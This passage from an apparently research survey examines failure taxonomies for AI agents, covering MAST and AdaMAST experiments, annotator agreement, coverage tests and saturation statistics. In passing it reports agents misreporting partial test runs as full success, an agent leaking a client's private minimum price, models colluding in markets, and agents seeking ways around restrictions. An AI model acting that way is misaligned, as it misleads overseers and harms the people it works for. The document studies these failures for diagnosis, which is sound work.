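| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 (60%) | Not tested |
| MAST | 34 of 50 (68%) | 101 of 150 (67.3%) |
| AdaMAST | 35 of 50 (70%) | 106 of 150 (70.7%) |

The two-point advantage over MAST with SWE-agent amounts to one task in a single run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the full benchmark of 500 tasks and found that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a two-point gain on those 500 tasks takes about nine runs. With only 50 tasks, it would take roughly 90. The SWE-agent results are therefore some evidence that a list of failures helps, but almost none that the list has to be specific to the system.

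The Claude Code results are a little stronger. AdaMAST beat the version without feedback in all three runs, by 10, 8 and 2 points, though its lead over MAST was only five successes in 150 attempts. Cemri and colleagues argue that AdaMAST turned occasional successes into reliable ones. But the number of tasks solved in all three runs rose only from 27 to 28, so most of the ten extra successes came on tasks the agent still solved only sometimes.

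The agents may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the codes. In one Claude Code run, a model used AdaMAST's taxonomy to label the failures in every session. It found 51 failures without feedback, 48 with AdaMAST and 36 with MAST. The most common failure was reporting a partial test run as a full success, which occurred 21 times without feedback and 23 times with AdaMAST. The agent solved five more tasks with AdaMAST's list than without it, but made almost as many of the listed failures. Perhaps it avoided the few failures that mattered most, or perhaps stopping to check was enough to improve its results.

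A better experiment for separating these explanations used 133 questions about documents, taken from the OfficeQA Pro benchmark. Both versions of the agent stopped to check and repair their work, but only one had AdaMAST's taxonomy. The version with the taxonomy answered 69 questions exactly right, compared with 59 for the other, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. When answers could be off by 5 percent, the scores were nearly equal, at 63.9 and 63.2 percent. The taxonomy may therefore have helped with precision more than with finding the right approach.

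Another experiment used the codes to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. The team also tried codes that AdaMAST had written for other domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the chosen attempt succeeded, for two of the three agents tested. The third was already close to the maximum.

| Codes used for selection | terminus-2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
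| No selection | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| MAST | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| AdaMAST for Terminal-Bench | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| AdaMAST for OlympiadBench | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| AdaMAST for science questions | 71.9% | 72.4% |

Codes written for competition problems worked as well as those written for the command-line tasks. Cutting the Terminal-Bench list from 44 codes to 5 also made no difference for terminus-2. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that the selection method relies heavily on general signals, such as the number of error messages, and can ignore codes that don't help. Success in this experiment therefore doesn't show that the codes describe how these agents fail.

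The fit seemed to matter more when a model read the codes directly. In a separate experiment, a search program repeatedly rewrote an agent system using feedback on its failures. On science questions, the resulting system averaged 37.8 percent with matching codes, 35.6 percent with codes for TheoremQA and 33.3 percent with codes for programming contests. The test had only 40 questions, so these gaps are uncertain. On OlympiadBench, with 655 test problems, the systems scored 87.9 percent after search with free-text feedback, 89.5 percent with MAST and 91.9 percent with AdaMAST. These scores are fairly precise for each final system, but the team ran the search only once per method, and another run might have found a better or worse system. In a smaller experiment on TheoremQA, a prose summary of the same failures did at least as well as the codes.

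Judging categories by their usefulness can also miss accurate ones. *MASIF* (2026) reports that 54.3 percent of successful multi-agent runs contained at least one failure in how the agents worked, while 24.8 percent of unsuccessful runs contained none. An agent can skip a check and still be right, so an accurate description of skipped checks might not predict the outcome. Cemri and colleagues had models check a TheoremQA run against each failure code before predicting whether it had succeeded. This made the predictions less accurate, because the models found real faults in successful runs and concluded that those runs had failed.

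Better performance is therefore good evidence that a taxonomy is useful for that purpose, but only weak evidence that its categories are accurate. A stronger test of accuracy would be to fix the cause given in one code and check whether that failure becomes rarer while the others stay as common as before.

### Comparing systems with different taxonomies

A team that builds its own taxonomy can't compare its failure rates directly with anyone else's. If two systems both use MAST, their rates of incorrect verification at least refer to the same definition. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, used MAST this way and found that agents ignoring each other's input was a larger problem on software repair than on customer-service tasks. Even a shared taxonomy has limits. Several of MAST's failure modes can occur only if agents communicate, so an agent working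 alone will automatically score well on them.

Failures are also hard to compare over time because AdaMAST revises its list as the system changes. The OlympiadBench taxonomy began with 36 codes and ended with 16. To compare the failures of four designs, Cemri and colleagues had to freeze the final list and apply it to all of them. That list came from developing one of the designs, so failures specific to the other three may have been recorded under the nearest available code.

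The three axes are meant to keep the taxonomies comparable, but they are too broad to help much. During the OlympiadBench search, role failures rose from 39.8 to 46.9 percent of the total, but the program was also adding roles to the system, so the increase doesn't show that any role was performing worse.

General lists have to change too. Microsoft (2026) added seven categories to its taxonomy of agent failures after a year of testing deployed systems by attacking them. *MAADBench* (2026) keeps MAST's three categories and adds one for an agent's own reasoning mistakes and another for errors that spread from one step to the next. Adding categories without changing the old ones preserves most comparisons with earlier results, although some cases that would have fit an old category may now go in a new one.

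Teams can also keep their specific codes and link each one to a general list. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* matches each of its failure modes to the nearest one in MAST and records whether the new mode is the same, is a more acute form, has a changed meaning, or has no equivalent in MAST. A team could then use the specific codes for repairs and the general ones for comparison. The links would also help the team find gaps in its own list, like those in Jarmak's early taxonomy.

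## A failure category that independent raters did not reproduce

A shared taxonomy makes failure rates comparable only if different raters put the same failures in the same category. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested this for one category, Compositional Collapse, in which a model notices a required part of a problem and later drops or misuses it. The study was originally meant to compare how twelve language models fail at school math problems in eleven languages, and Collapse came out as the most common failure in all twelve. Beesetty withdrew that result after examining how the labels were produced.

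An LLM annotator, Claude Sonnet 5, assigned the labels. It read each question, the correct answer and the model's output, and judged whether the model had answered correctly. It also looked separately for evidence of three failure modes: Collapse, broken formatting, and "Reasoning Drift," in which the early steps are correct but a later step introduces an error that spreads through the rest. Failures with no evidence of any of these went into a fourth category. Of the 2,316 graded outputs, 1,546 were failures.

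### How the order of the tests decided the result

In an invented problem, pens cost $2 each for the first ten and $1.50 each after that. Someone buys 16 pens and pays with $40, and the task is to work out their change. A model writes that the price drops after the tenth pen and correctly calculates that the first ten cost $20. It then charges $2 for each of the other six, gets a total of $32, and gives the change as $8 instead of $11.

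This failure counts as Collapse because the model mentioned the lower price and then didn't use it. It also counts as Drift because the first steps were right and one later error made the total and the change wrong. The annotator could record evidence for both, but each failure got only one label. A program chose the label by testing the categories in a fixed order, with Collapse first, and keeping the first match.

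Half of the failures were like this. Beesetty's results for different orders imply the following breakdown:

| Evidence the annotator recorded | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26.4% |
| Drift only | 14.9% |
| More than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift | 50.1% |
| None | 8.5% |

The program assigns nearly all the failures in the third row to whichever category it tests for first, Collapse or Drift. Across the six test orders that affect the result, Collapse's share ranges from 26.4 to 76.4 percent. Reversing the order of the Collapse and Drift tests changes the most common category in eleven of the twelve models.

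The exception is Claude Sonnet 5, which also did the annotating. Only 10.9 percent of its failures had evidence for more than one category, compared with 30.5 to 72.3 percent for the other models. Its failures may have been easier to classify, or it may have annotated its own work differently, but we can't tell which from the study.

Comparisons between models also depend on the order. When Collapse comes first, it accounts for 50.0 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures and 62.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's. When Drift comes first, Collapse's shares are about 11 and 52 percent, so the gap between the two models grows from 12.5 percentage points to about 41.

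The simplest remedy is to keep every label that applies, as the MAST annotators did by marking each failure mode as present or absent. Beesetty now reports the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, which ranges from 50.0 to 90.2 percent across the models and doesn't depend on the order of the categories. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, also suggest allowing several labels. They studied the mistakes of school students, not AI systems, using a codebook that told coders to assign the first matching category. Two researchers who knew the codebook well still disagreed on 29 of 100 cases before discussing them. Teams that need a single label, for example to decide what to repair first, can still choose an order, but they should explain it and show how the results change under other orders.

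### What native speakers found

Keeping all the labels doesn't help if the annotator had poor evidence for them. To check that evidence, Beesetty had eleven native speakers, one for each language, read 179 transcripts. They judged whether each final answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They weren't shown the category's name or the annotator's verdict.

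The reviewers and the annotator agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were correct, with a kappa of 0.932. On the 142 answers that the reviewers considered wrong, they agreed very little about Collapse:

| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: Collapse** | 38 | 56 |
| **Annotator: not Collapse** | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142, or 50.7 percent. Given how often each side used the label, they would have agreed on 45.7 percent by chance, so kappa is only 0.093. The raw agreement is also poor, so uneven labels alone don't explain the low kappa.

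The category might still have been too vague for anyone to apply, so Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers. These reviewers marked 21 "Unclear." On the other 121, the two rounds of reviewers agreed 83.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.659, while neither round's kappa with the annotator was above 0.094. Counting every "Unclear" as Collapse lowers the kappa between the two rounds to 0.467, which is still much higher than either round's kappa with the annotator. People could apply the category fairly consistently, at least when they felt able to decide.

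Using a second model as the check would have been misleading. Given the annotator's original prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an agreement score of 0.333 with the annotator on those 121 answers, but only 0.064 and 0.090 with the two rounds of reviewers. Cohn and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern. Three models from different companies had agreement scores of 0.755 to 0.781 with each other, but only 0.524 to 0.597 with the final human labels. All three tended to classify other kinds of mistake as a "conceptual gap," so their majority vote (0.568) did no better than the best single model.

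### The same model with different instructions

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 exactly the same instructions as the human reviewers. On the 106 answers that both the model and the reviewers labeled, its agreement with the second round of reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the agreement between people. It also no longer labeled answers as Collapse more often than people did. Its new labels agreed with its earlier ones at only 0.197.

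The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original prompt counted parts of a problem that the model had invented, as well as those it had noticed. It also told the annotator to look for evidence of every failure mode in every transcript, which encourages the annotator to find some. The reviewers instead answered a single yes-or-no question about answers already judged wrong. The original prompt also included no example, and it told the annotator to judge the transcript against the reference answer. The experiment changed all four at once, so we don't know which mattered.

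These results indicate that the problem was the prompt and how it posed the question, rather than the concept. The two rounds of reviewers agreed with each other, which they would not have done if the concept were too vague to use. The model was also able to recognize Collapse, since new instructions were enough to bring its labels close to the human ones.

The reviewers' example was a very clear case, in which a model computed a quantity and then left it out of the final step. People and models who saw this example may have agreed partly because they all looked for similar cases. Their agreement therefore applies to Collapse as this definition and example present it, and a different example might give a different result.

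The original prompt may also have defined a broader category with the same name. The study could have tested this by giving people the original wording, but it didn't. If they then agreed with the original annotator, there would be two usable categories that need different names; otherwise, the problem would be the original wording.

Prompts may affect other failure counts too. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) tested whether agents use tools properly and had two LLM annotators label the results. One annotator's prompt went through the possible labels in order, and the other's asked for evidence before a label. The annotators agreed fairly well (0.773), but the one with the ordered prompt judged tool use faultless about 6 percentage points less often. The annotators were also different models, so either the prompt or the model could explain the gap. Beesetty's experiment is more informative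 about the effect of prompts because it kept the model the same.

### Mistranslated problems that looked like a model failure

The original annotator found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first round of reviewers did, and the gap was largest in Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. Beesetty looked at which problems produced the gap and found a fault in the benchmark. Without that check, the gap could easily have been reported as a bias against output in less widely used languages.

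Two of the problems are about what percentage of some puppies have spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots," so all 702 of his puppies are spotted. Another 99 puppies also have spots, which makes 801 out of 900, or 89 percent. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots," so someone reading them could reasonably count only the 99 and answer 11 percent.

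All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages, and the Bengali transcripts generally answered 11 percent. The annotator labeled 27 of the 32 sampled transcripts as Collapse, while the two rounds of reviewers gave 4 and 8 that label. These models had solved the problem as presented. One reviewer noted that the model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned."

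Beesetty reports that excluding these two problems lowers the ratio of the annotator's Collapse labels to the reviewers' from 1.81 to 1.17. But that calculation also excludes 25 transcripts in languages with a correct translation. Excluding only the 32 with the faulty translation leaves 67 Collapse labels from the annotator and 48 from the reviewers, a ratio of 1.40. The mistranslation therefore accounts for a little over half of the annotator's extra labels. Most of the rest are in Telugu and are hard to interpret, because the author did the first round of reviewing in that language.

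Even without the whole group of problems, the annotator and the first reviewers agree poorly on individual answers (kappa = 0.180).

An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation caught other errors. In one Chinese problem, the translation had changed eight vacant apartments per complex to all the apartments, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. But the comparison couldn't detect the missing spots, because the number 13 was still there. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a similar benchmark, had people verify its machine translations, which is slower but can catch missing words. Teams could also ask the annotator whether the question supports the reference answer before it looks for failures. When every model fails the same problem in one language, the problem itself is worth checking.

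### Limits of the study and four recommended checks

The study's 22 problems repeat eight structures with different numbers, and the study closely examined only one category, using one original prompt. Overlapping labels can affect any taxonomy that keeps only the first match, but there is no evidence yet that better instructions would help other categories as much.

The 179 transcripts are also not a random sample. Beesetty chose most of them to balance the annotator's labels, which gave flagged transcripts more weight than they have in the full dataset. The factor of 1.81 therefore isn't an estimate for the benchmark, and kappa might differ in a random sample. Each round had only one reviewer per language, so differences in how strict the reviewers were can look like differences between languages. Two raters can disagree about individual failures and still find similar rates, so the disagreements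 might not change the ranking of the models, but the sample is too small to tell.

Before anyone compares failure rates across models, Beesetty recommends four checks:

1. Change the order of the tests. If the leading category changes, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order.
2. Report how many failures have evidence for more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases.
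4. If the annotator and the people disagree mostly in one direction, find the items responsible before reporting the gap as a general rate.

The first two need only the labels a team already has. The third takes more work, and a convenient sample can defeat its purpose. When reviews had come in for only six languages, which happened to be the ones in which the models did best, the annotator and the reviewers found Collapse at nearly the same rate, 62.1 and 58.6 percent.

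Two other steps did the most to locate the fault, though neither is listed separately. The second round of reviewers showed that people could apply the category, and the new prompt showed that the model could too. Once a team has human labels, giving the annotator the human instructions takes very little work.

### Some categories are easier to agree on than others

A single kappa for a whole taxonomy can be high even when raters don't reproduce one of its categories, as happened with Collapse. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 800 runs of AI agents carrying out research projects from first idea to final report. Its taxonomy has 45 failure patterns in four groups. Three experts rated 50 runs, apparently the same ones in each of five rounds, and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the last round. An LLM judge that could open the agents' files and run their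 code agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.75.

The experts agreed more easily on visible contradictions, such as code that doesn't do what the report claims, than on failures that require a judgment about the agent's thinking, such as settling on one hypothesis too early. Fei and colleagues therefore treat the results for one group, "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability," as less certain. They don't publish agreement figures for individual patterns or groups, so readers can't tell how much less certain those results are.

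Their counts offer a rough substitute, because the judge's analyses present some failures as established and qualify others. Qualified failures make up about 34 percent of the cognitive group and 18 percent of the group for claims that don't match the evidence, which fits the experts' experience. But they also make up 46 percent of the engineering faults, which Fei and colleagues consider relatively easy to judge. The qualifications may therefore reflect a fault's severity as well as the judge's confidence.

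The groups also don't neatly separate visible failures from invisible ones. The most common pattern, found in 82.5 percent of runs, is "uncorrected self-awareness," in which an agent identifies a serious flaw in its own work and doesn't fix it. This pattern is in the less certain group, but a reader can often confirm it by comparing two passages. In one run, the agent reported that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4 percent. It then wrote in its review that the neural network was almost certainly broken and the finding "uninterpretable," but the abstract still opened with the 22.4 percent figure.

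Fei and colleagues put this case under a different pattern, "unremediated adversarial evidence," in the scientific integrity group. Both definitions fit the case. The labeling model had to assign one pattern to each problem it found, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between these two. As with Collapse and Drift, the choice affects the totals, and here it also determines which root cause the problem is attributed to.

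Soni does publish agreement for each failure mode, between the two LLM annotators and a rule-based program:

| Failure mode | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a tool it needs | 89% | 0.78 |
| Adds invented information to the result | 84% | 0.60 |
| Ignores the tool's result | 86% | 0.53 |
| Uses a tool it doesn't need | 95% | 0.23 |

The first three rows follow the expected pattern. It is easy to see whether an agent called a tool, but deciding whether its answer reflects the result takes some interpretation, and the program sometimes labeled a faithful paraphrase as a failure. The last row breaks the pattern, because an unnecessary tool call is as easy to see as a missing one, yet this category has the lowest kappa. The raters still agreed on 95 percent of the cases, and Soni attributes the low kappa to how rare the failure was.

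Human and LLM raters can also have difficulty with different categories. Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, had two people sort 300 outputs into six categories. All 21 disagreements were about whether a correct answer had enough reasoning behind it. Two LLM judges, given 600 other outputs, agreed fairly well on that distinction. But they agreed on none of the 36 cases of "Confidence Snowballing," in which one early error spreads through otherwise correct reasoning. The two people had agreed perfectly on that category, though the paper doesn't say how many cases they saw.

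This resembles the trouble with Collapse, since people could apply the category and the automated judges could not. Oladri and colleagues explain that a single early error is hard for a judge to notice. The judges may also have disagreed because an early error can be a skipped step, which has its own category, and each output gets only one label. Because agreement was so poor, Oladri and colleagues treat Confidence Snowballing as less certain. Yet they report in their abstract that its share of one small model's wrong answers fell from 15.8 percent to almost zero when the model's weights were stored at lower precision. The fall could be real, but it depends on labels that a second judge never confirmed. People could test it directly by labeling some of that model's wrong answers at both levels of precision.

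## Missed categories: testing a taxonomy on failures from outside its sample

Agreement scores don't reveal gaps in a taxonomy, so researchers have to test its coverage separately, using failures its creators had not seen. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) ran such a test on a taxonomy of 65 failure types, and also checked how many of the failures in their study fit MAST's categories.

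### Sixty-five types from papers and bug reports

Li and colleagues collected failures from research papers and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Papers from the five years up to mid-2025 supplied 397 records. Keyword searches on GitHub produced about 7,000 hits. The team removed duplicates, ordinary software bugs and reports with too little context, which left 467 bug reports and proposed changes.

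The team counted "failure episodes" because one bug report can describe several failures and several comments can describe the same one. Each episode is a single fault with its symptom, its context and, where known, its cause or fix. A language model split the reports into single-fault steps without access to the taxonomy, so it couldn't divide the text to suit the categories. People then checked the divisions. This produced 1,196 episodes from 229 projects.

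The team first open-coded the records from the papers, merged labels that meant the same thing, and split failures that looked alike but had different causes or needed different repairs. They then tried the draft taxonomy on the GitHub episodes and set aside those that didn't fit. When several of these shared a mechanism, they added a type for it and went back over the records they had already coded. They froze the taxonomy when, on another pass, every recurring mechanism had a type.

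The GitHub episodes showed how much a list based on one kind of source can miss. None of the 397 literature records was about badly formatted input, but 65 GitHub episodes were. Failures of external tools and services made up 2.8 percent of the literature records and 26.3 percent of the GitHub episodes, while planning failures made up 8.1 percent of the literature records and 0.7 percent of the GitHub episodes. Li and colleagues caution that these shares partly reflect which failures are visible in each source. A developer can easily report that a service returned an error, but may not notice that the agent's plan was poor.

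The literature search was repeated for July 2025 to September 2026 to test the taxonomy's coverage. Twelve new studies qualified, containing 69 failure records. The frozen taxonomy had a type for 68 of them. The remaining record concerned "context collapse," which may become a new type.

Freezing the taxonomy first makes this a fairer test than most taxonomies have had, but 68 out of 69 is a weaker result than it looks because the 65 types include general labels for failures that coders can attribute to the agent or to something outside it, but can't describe more precisely. In the GitHub data, 77 episodes have the general label for outside causes. A record can therefore count as fitting the taxonomy even if none of the specific types describes its failure, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 68 records were given a general label.

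The new records also came from the same kind of source as the original list. Recent GitHub reports would have been a harder test, because the literature had already missed a common type of GitHub failure. Even if the 69 records were independent, one miss would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 8 percent. Records from the same paper probably resemble each other, which makes the result even less certain. Li and colleagues don't claim that the test establishes saturation.

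### How many of these failures MAST can express

The team also matched its 65 types to MAST's 14 modes. By this method, 63 percent of the GitHub episodes and 67 percent of the literature records belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. As a check, they took 50 random episodes and judged for each one whether MAST could express it. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Judged singly: MAST can express it | Judged singly: MAST can't |
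|---|---|---|
| **Its type has a MAST counterpart** | 7 | 10 |
| **Its type has no counterpart** | 4 | 29 |

When the team checked each episode individually, 39 of the 50 (78 percent) fell outside MAST, compared with 33 when it checked by type. The two methods agreed on 36 episodes. They would have agreed on about 29 or 30 by chance, so kappa is only about 0.32. Whether a failure fits a taxonomy is evidently hard to judge. One possible reason, based on the ten episodes in the top right cell, is that a broad type can resemble a MAST mode even when a particular failure of that type doesn't.

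Much of the gap on GitHub comes from different definitions of failure. Li and colleagues record a "non-agentic" failure when, for example, an agent sends a valid request to a service that is down. Such failures make up 568 of the 1,196 GitHub episodes. MAST concentrates on failures that a better-designed agent system could fix. If MAST can express none of the 568, they account for about three quarters of the gap, and MAST covers roughly 70 percent of the remaining episodes.

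That explanation doesn't work for the literature records, because the team classified only 100 of the 397 as non-agentic. Even if MAST can't express any of those, it also has no counterpart for more than half of the other 297. Many of the literature records concern agents that misinterpret what they perceive or fail to acquire knowledge they need, and none of MAST's modes is defined in those terms. (The split between agentic and non-agentic is less certain here, because it relies partly on a language model's labels.)

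Conversely, every MAST mode matches at least one of the 65 types. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate, so a team debugging conversations between agents would lose detail by switching from it. They also point out that a taxonomy that can describe more failures isn't necessarily better at diagnosing them.

### Moving MAST to other settings

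Two other studies compared MAST with failures in settings that its creators had not examined. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* derives 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or companies, some cooperating and others competing. In its comparison with MAST, 5 of the 20 modes occur in both settings, 6 are more acute forms of a MAST mode, 2 change the meaning of a MAST mode, and 7 have no MAST equivalent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The table shows what happened to some of the modes.

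| MAST mode | Agents working for different people | One agent using a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Disobey task specification | An agent drops or alters a limit it was given, or follows a private instruction against the evidence | Kept |
| Disobey role specification | An agent looks for a way around its restrictions | Removed |
| Step repetition | Not applicable | Split into failing to find a new plan and failing to notice that an action had no effect |
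| Loss of conversation history | Not applicable | Losing track of information from earlier steps |
| Information withholding | Reversed: an agent reveals private information | Losing track of information from earlier steps |
| Premature termination | An agent files its work before another agent has replied | Kept |

Borrowing a category can be worse than leaving a gap, because the category can classify correct behavior as a failure. MAST's "information withholding" is an example. In the systems behind MAST, all the agents work toward the same goal, so an agent shouldn't keep useful information to itself. But an agent negotiating a lease is supposed to hide its client's lowest acceptable price. In one run, a seller's agent included its client's $350,000 minimum when it confirmed the agreed terms to the buyer's agent, although its instructions had told it to keep that figure private. The agreement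 passed every check on the outcome. A rater using MAST has no mode for this disclosure, but might have marked "information withholding" if the agent had followed its instructions.

The comparison depends on how the researchers drew their categories. For example, they left out step repetition, but they describe agents that keep asking other agents for something those agents have already reported as unavailable, sometimes until the whole team is stuck in a loop. This looks much like step repetition, although they classify it as "delegation without integration." They describe the mapping as approximate.

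The paper also makes no claims about how often each failure occurs, so 7 new modes out of 20 can't be compared with Li and colleagues' 63 percent. The seven could account for most of the failures in these teams or hardly any.

Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 23 of the scores were wrong, either because the checker had rejected a valid solution or because the task was impossible. Another five were unclear, which left 122 genuine failures.

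Splitting step repetition was useful. In 20 of the failures, the agent kept returning to a plan that didn't work. In 36, it had a workable plan but didn't notice that its action had changed nothing. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show no results. A program could flag such cases by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen, though it would need testing so that it didn't flag pages that were still loading. Only 9 failures went into the category that Dong and colleagues added for choosing the wrong button or position on the screen. MAST's main weakness in this setting was combining failures that need different repairs.

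Six of the 122 failures fell outside the adapted taxonomy, and another eight were ambiguous. Dong and colleagues calibrated the codebook on eight separate runs and excluded those runs from the results, so this is a test on new material. Six misses in 122 is compatible with a true miss rate from 2 to 10 percent. Dong and colleagues don't describe the six failures, which would be the most helpful cases for improving the taxonomy.

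In all three comparisons, the people who judged MAST's coverage were presenting their own taxonomy. A more neutral test would use raters who had worked on neither taxonomy. They would describe a random set of new failures before seeing any categories, then try to assign each one to a category, with "none of these" allowed.

### What saturation can show

Researchers who don't test their taxonomy on outside failures usually rely on saturation. How much saturation proves depends on how many cases they read and how they chose them.

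Consider a failure that nobody has seen yet. If it occurs in a share $p$ of all runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the "rule of three":

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Medical researchers use this rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives $3/n$ as the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk. If a failure never appears in 150 independent runs, its true rate could still be about 2 percent. At that rate, an agent that handled 10,000 tasks a day would fail this way about 200 times.

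The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety. The MAST team read about 150 traces from five systems. If they divided the traces evenly, a failure specific to one system could appear in only about 30 of them, so it could affect nearly 10 percent of that system's runs and still have been missed.

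Interview researchers often find that 12 to 16 interviews are enough for saturation. But *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* notes that small samples recover only the most common themes. A theme that one person in 20 would mention has a 44 percent chance of not coming up in 16 interviews.

The rule of three is about one particular failure. A team may be more interested in the chance that the next failure will be of *any* kind missing from its list. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while working on the German Enigma codes, calculates this from the number of categories with exactly one case, $f_1$, and the total number of failures, $n$:

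$$\hat{p}_0 = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

For example, if a team has sorted 200 failures and 6 of its categories have a single case each, the estimate is 6/200, or 3 percent. This is because a failure set aside at random from the 200 has a 6 in 200 chance of being the only member of its category, in which case the category would not appear among the other 199. *STADS* (2018) uses the same estimate in software testing to measure how likely a program is to do something new if testing continues.

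Ecologists have a related formula, called Chao1, for estimating how many species live in a place, including those they haven't seen. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* gives it as:

$$\hat{S} = S_{obs} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here $S_{obs}$ is the number of species observed and $f_2$ is the number observed exactly twice. Suppose the team with 200 failures has found 14 categories, 6 of them with one case and 3 with two. The estimate is 14 + 0.995 × 36/6, or about 20. This is a lower bound, so at least 6 categories are probably missing. By the Good–Turing estimate, the missing categories together account for about 3 percent of failures, so each would average half a percent or less. Finding them might not be worth the effort if they were minor annoyances, but it would be if one of them could cause the loss of a customer's records.

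### A stopping rule in practice

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied "silent failures," in which an AI agent writes or repairs code that passes its functional tests but contains a security weakness. Seven agent systems attempted 150 tasks, and the team confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 usable traces. They sorted these into ten codes, such as keeping a dangerous command or writing a password into the program. They stopped coding traces after two consecutive batches of 50 produced no new codes.

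By the rule of three, finding no new code in 100 traces would limit any single missing kind of failure to about 3 percent of traces. But only 16.5 percent of the traces contained a confirmed silent failure, so 3 percent of all traces is equivalent to about 18 percent of the failures. If every trace in the two batches contained a confirmed failure, the limit would be about 3 percent of failures. The paper doesn't specify whether the batches are drawn from all traces or only from those with confirmed failures.

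The final counts look better. Two of the ten codes have one case each, so the Good–Turing estimate is 2/170, or about 1.2 percent. Because no code has exactly two cases, Chao1 replaces the fraction $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ with $f_1(f_1-1)/2$, which gives an estimate of 11 codes, one more than the team found.

However, none of these calculations is really valid for this study, because they all assume a random sample. Bai and colleagues chose their last 50 tasks partly to find more cases of patterns that had few. This is sensible theoretical sampling, but it can raise a code from one case to three, which lowers the Good–Turing estimate even if just as many kinds of failure remain unseen.

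The traces weren't independent either. All seven systems used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and attempted the same tasks. If the batches were ordered by task, 100 traces would cover only 14 or 15 tasks. In the worst case, where all seven systems always failed a task in the same way, a failure that affected nearly a fifth of tasks could have been missed.

Theoretical sampling is still a good way to build a taxonomy. *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) simulated different ways of choosing sources and counted how many sources each needed for every code to appear at least once. Choosing sources for the new codes they would add required significantly fewer sources than choosing at random. The number needed also depended more on how likely the codes were to appear than on how many codes there were. A team could therefore build its list through theoretical sampling, then draw a separate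 random sample to estimate what the list is missing.

The Good–Turing estimate requires counts from before the team merged or dropped any rare codes. When Li and colleagues tried their draft on GitHub, they added a type only if several episodes shared a mechanism. No type added at that stage could have a single case, however many unusual failures they found, so using the finished list would make the estimate too low. AutoTraceGT's stopping rule has a similar weakness because it counts additions made by a program that favors merging.

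The estimates also depend on how finely the team divides its failures, because the formulas estimate only how many categories are missing at that level of detail. Bai and colleagues put 36 failures under "weak mitigation," including a poor check on file paths, an incomplete list of permitted commands, and a restricted environment that an attacker could escape. If they had given each kind of defense its own code, some codes would probably have had only one case, and the same 170 failures would have produced a higher estimate of what was missing.

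### Why a taxonomy misses a failure

These formulas deal with failures that are missing from a taxonomy because they are rare. But Jarmak's early taxonomy omitted failure modes that dominated the project's own traces, so rarity can't be the only reason failures are missed.

Some failures can't occur in the setting the researchers sampled. In ChatDev, all the agents work for the same user, so no number of ChatDev traces would show buyers' agents colluding against a seller. Even in the study of agents working for different people, no model colluded unless its instructions raised the idea. When the instructions did, some models colluded in almost every market, while others consistently refused. If the researchers had run only the version without those instructions, they would have seen no collusion, however many times they ran it, and might have left it off their list. Logs selected for harm,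 by contrast, leave out conversations in which a chatbot prevented it.

In other cases, the failure happened but the trace doesn't contain the evidence. Dong and colleagues had two language models judge the 150 computer-use runs with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one model's verdicts and 13 of the other's. Without them, one model recognized 8 valid solutions as wrongly failed, down from 14, and the other recognized 6, down from 10.

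Evidence of a failure can also be in another agent's trace. In one legal task, an agent wrote in its memo that it had not reviewed an expert report because nobody had provided it. Another agent on its contact list had the report, but the first agent had never asked for it. Someone who read only the first agent's trace would see an honest note about missing material.

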